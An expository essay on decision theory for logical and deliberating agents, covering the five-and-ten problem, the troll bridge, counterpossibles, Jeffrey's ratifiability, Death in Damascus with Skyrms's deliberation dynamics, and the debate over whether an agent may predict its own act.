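An agent that demands proof can reasonably refuse to cross a bridge it can't prove safe, but it is odd for the agent to be certain that the bridge would collapse. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* argues that this reasoning runs backwards. The proof search causes the agent's action, but the agent starts from the action and infers what the search must have found. When we ask what would happen if we pressed a switch, we don't first infer what kind of person would press it. In causal models, we rule out such inferences by cutting the links between an action and its causes before we work out its consequences, but nobody has found a satisfactory counterpart for logical facts.

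The inference seems flawed, even though one could defend it on the grounds that this agent really would cross only if its logic had failed. A chess player who assessed every surprising move by thinking "only a fool would play this, so I would lose" would never discover a good one.

The mistake does more harm when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose that the agent takes the action with the higher expected payoff, except that it crosses whenever it gives crossing a probability of 0. This exception is the natural translation of the chicken rule. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the exception. Now suppose that PA proves that crossing makes the bridge collapse. The agent's probabilities respect proofs, so crossing looks worse than staying. The agent could then cross only because of the exception, and the bridge would collapse. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that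 crossing makes the bridge collapse. The agent stays even if a collapse would leave it only a millionth of a unit worse off than staying, because the argument makes it certain of the collapse.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses a different translation, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. An agent that never tries an action can hold a false belief about it indefinitely, and random trials provide some evidence. But that evidence comes from random actions by earlier, simpler versions of the agent, and a troll could punish random crossings too.

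Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, say that formalizing an agent's reasoning about its own choice requires a theory of counterpossibles, which is still missing. Counterpossibles are conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. A fixed program on a fixed input has only one possible output, so a conditional that begins "if this program returned the other action" is a counterpossible. One of their two attempts uses proof search and the other graphical models.

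### Ratifiable choices

Decision theorists had already studied agents whose beliefs about their own acts affect what they should do. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Richard Jeffrey separated deciding on an act from carrying it out. A choice is ratifiable if, assuming the agent has finally decided on it, carrying it out has at least as high an expected payoff as doing anything else.

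Suppose you play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs against someone who reaches the same decision as you 90% of the time. If you have decided to cooperate, your partner probably has too. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7, but switching to defection at the last moment is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so cooperation is not ratifiable. If you have decided to defect, defecting is worth 0.3 and switching to cooperation is worth −0.7, so defection is ratifiable.

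The proof-based agent cooperated with its copy, but an agent following Jeffrey's test would defect against a near-copy. Jeffrey's agent treats its decision as evidence about its partner, then holds the partner's act fixed while comparing its own options. The proof-based agent, like a superrational player, lets the copy's act vary with its own.

The test would also reject the $5, because an agent that had decided to take it would still expect the $10 bill to be worth $10. But this takes for granted that the agent knows what it would get by taking the other bill. The five-and-ten problem arises because the agent has to derive that from a false assumption.

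### Death in Damascus

Some problems have no ratifiable choice. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known one in 1978, adapting a story by Somerset Maugham. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death goes to the city named in a very reliable prediction of where the man will be, and the man survives only if he is in the other city.

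If he decides to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that Death will be there, so he would do better to stay in Damascus. If he decides to stay, he would do better to flee. Each decision gives him a reason to make the other, as in the rule A ↔ ¬A. He can resolve this by choosing each city with probability one half, which is also the solution for two programs when one copies the other and the other does the opposite.

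Let p be the man's own probability that he will go to Aleppo, and count survival as 1 and death as 0. If Death's prediction is perfect, the man should think that Death will be in Aleppo with probability p. Going there then has an expected payoff of 1 − p and staying has one of p, which are equal only at p = 1/2. If the journey lowers his payoff by 0.2, the two are equal when 1 − p − 0.2 = p, which gives p = 0.4.

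Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), treated deliberation as a search for such a balance. A deliberator starts with some probabilities for the available acts and calculates their expected payoffs. The deliberator then raises the probabilities of the acts that look better than average, which changes the expected payoffs, and recalculates. Under one of Skyrms's rules, the deliberator adds to each better-than-average act's probability the amount by which its expected payoff exceeds the current average, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the man starts 80% sure that he will flee, the average payoff is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Staying exceeds it by 0.48, so the probability of fleeing falls to 0.8/1.48, or about 0.541.

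| Round | Probability of Aleppo | Expected payoff of Aleppo | Expected payoff of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.459 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 0.518 | 0.482 | 0.518 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.508 |

The probabilities approach one half. Because the rule is continuous, it always has a fixed point, a state of belief that further deliberation would not change. When several players deliberate like this and know each other's probabilities at every stage, their joint fixed points are the Nash equilibria of the game.

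The fixed point of the man's beliefs does not settle which city he should choose, because at p = 1/2 he is indifferent between them but must still be in one. The calculation also values both acts at 1/2, although he is certain that Death, a perfect predictor, will find him wherever he goes. He has a real chance of survival only if he can toss a coin whose result Death cannot foresee.

### May a deliberating agent predict its own act?

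Skyrms's method requires the agent to assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision model should contain no such probabilities, and Isaac Levi defended the same view with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction."

The betting argument starts from the idea that someone's probabilities should show in the bets they will accept. Suppose the agent with the two bills is offered a ticket that pays $20 if it takes the $5. With the ticket, taking the $5 brings in $25 instead of the $10 it could get without it, so the agent gains by buying the ticket at any price below $15. Paying close to $15 would normally indicate a probability of almost 75%, yet the agent may have been sure before the offer that it would take the $10. The ticket gives it a reason to change its mind, so we can't infer its earlier belief from the price.

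Levi's deeper argument is that an agent can't treat an act as an option if it is already certain it won't do it. If the agent also knows that it will choose rationally, it can rule out every inferior act before comparing any of them, which leaves it nothing to deliberate about.

In 2002, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz both pointed out in reply that the betting argument shows that bets are a bad way to measure an agent's beliefs about its own choice, not that nobody has such beliefs. While still reading a menu, most people can say that they will probably order coffee.

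Death in Damascus gives a further reason to reject a complete ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts. Suppose the prediction is 90% reliable whichever city the man chooses, and let p be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. If he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, he is committed to p = 1/2. To avoid having a probability for his act, he would have to give up his opinion about either Death's plans or the prediction's reliability, and he needs both opinions to see why his choice is difficult.

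Levi's point about certainty still holds despite these replies, and the five-and-ten problem is a precise example of it. Once the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, it can no longer assess what taking it would bring. The chicken rule enforces the part of Levi's ban that matters here, since it prevents proofs that rule out an action but still lets the agent assign its actions any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

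An agent that doesn't compare alternatives can be certain of its own action without harm. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, its proof that the copy cooperates also proves that FairBot itself cooperates, but its decision doesn't depend on what would have happened if it had defected.
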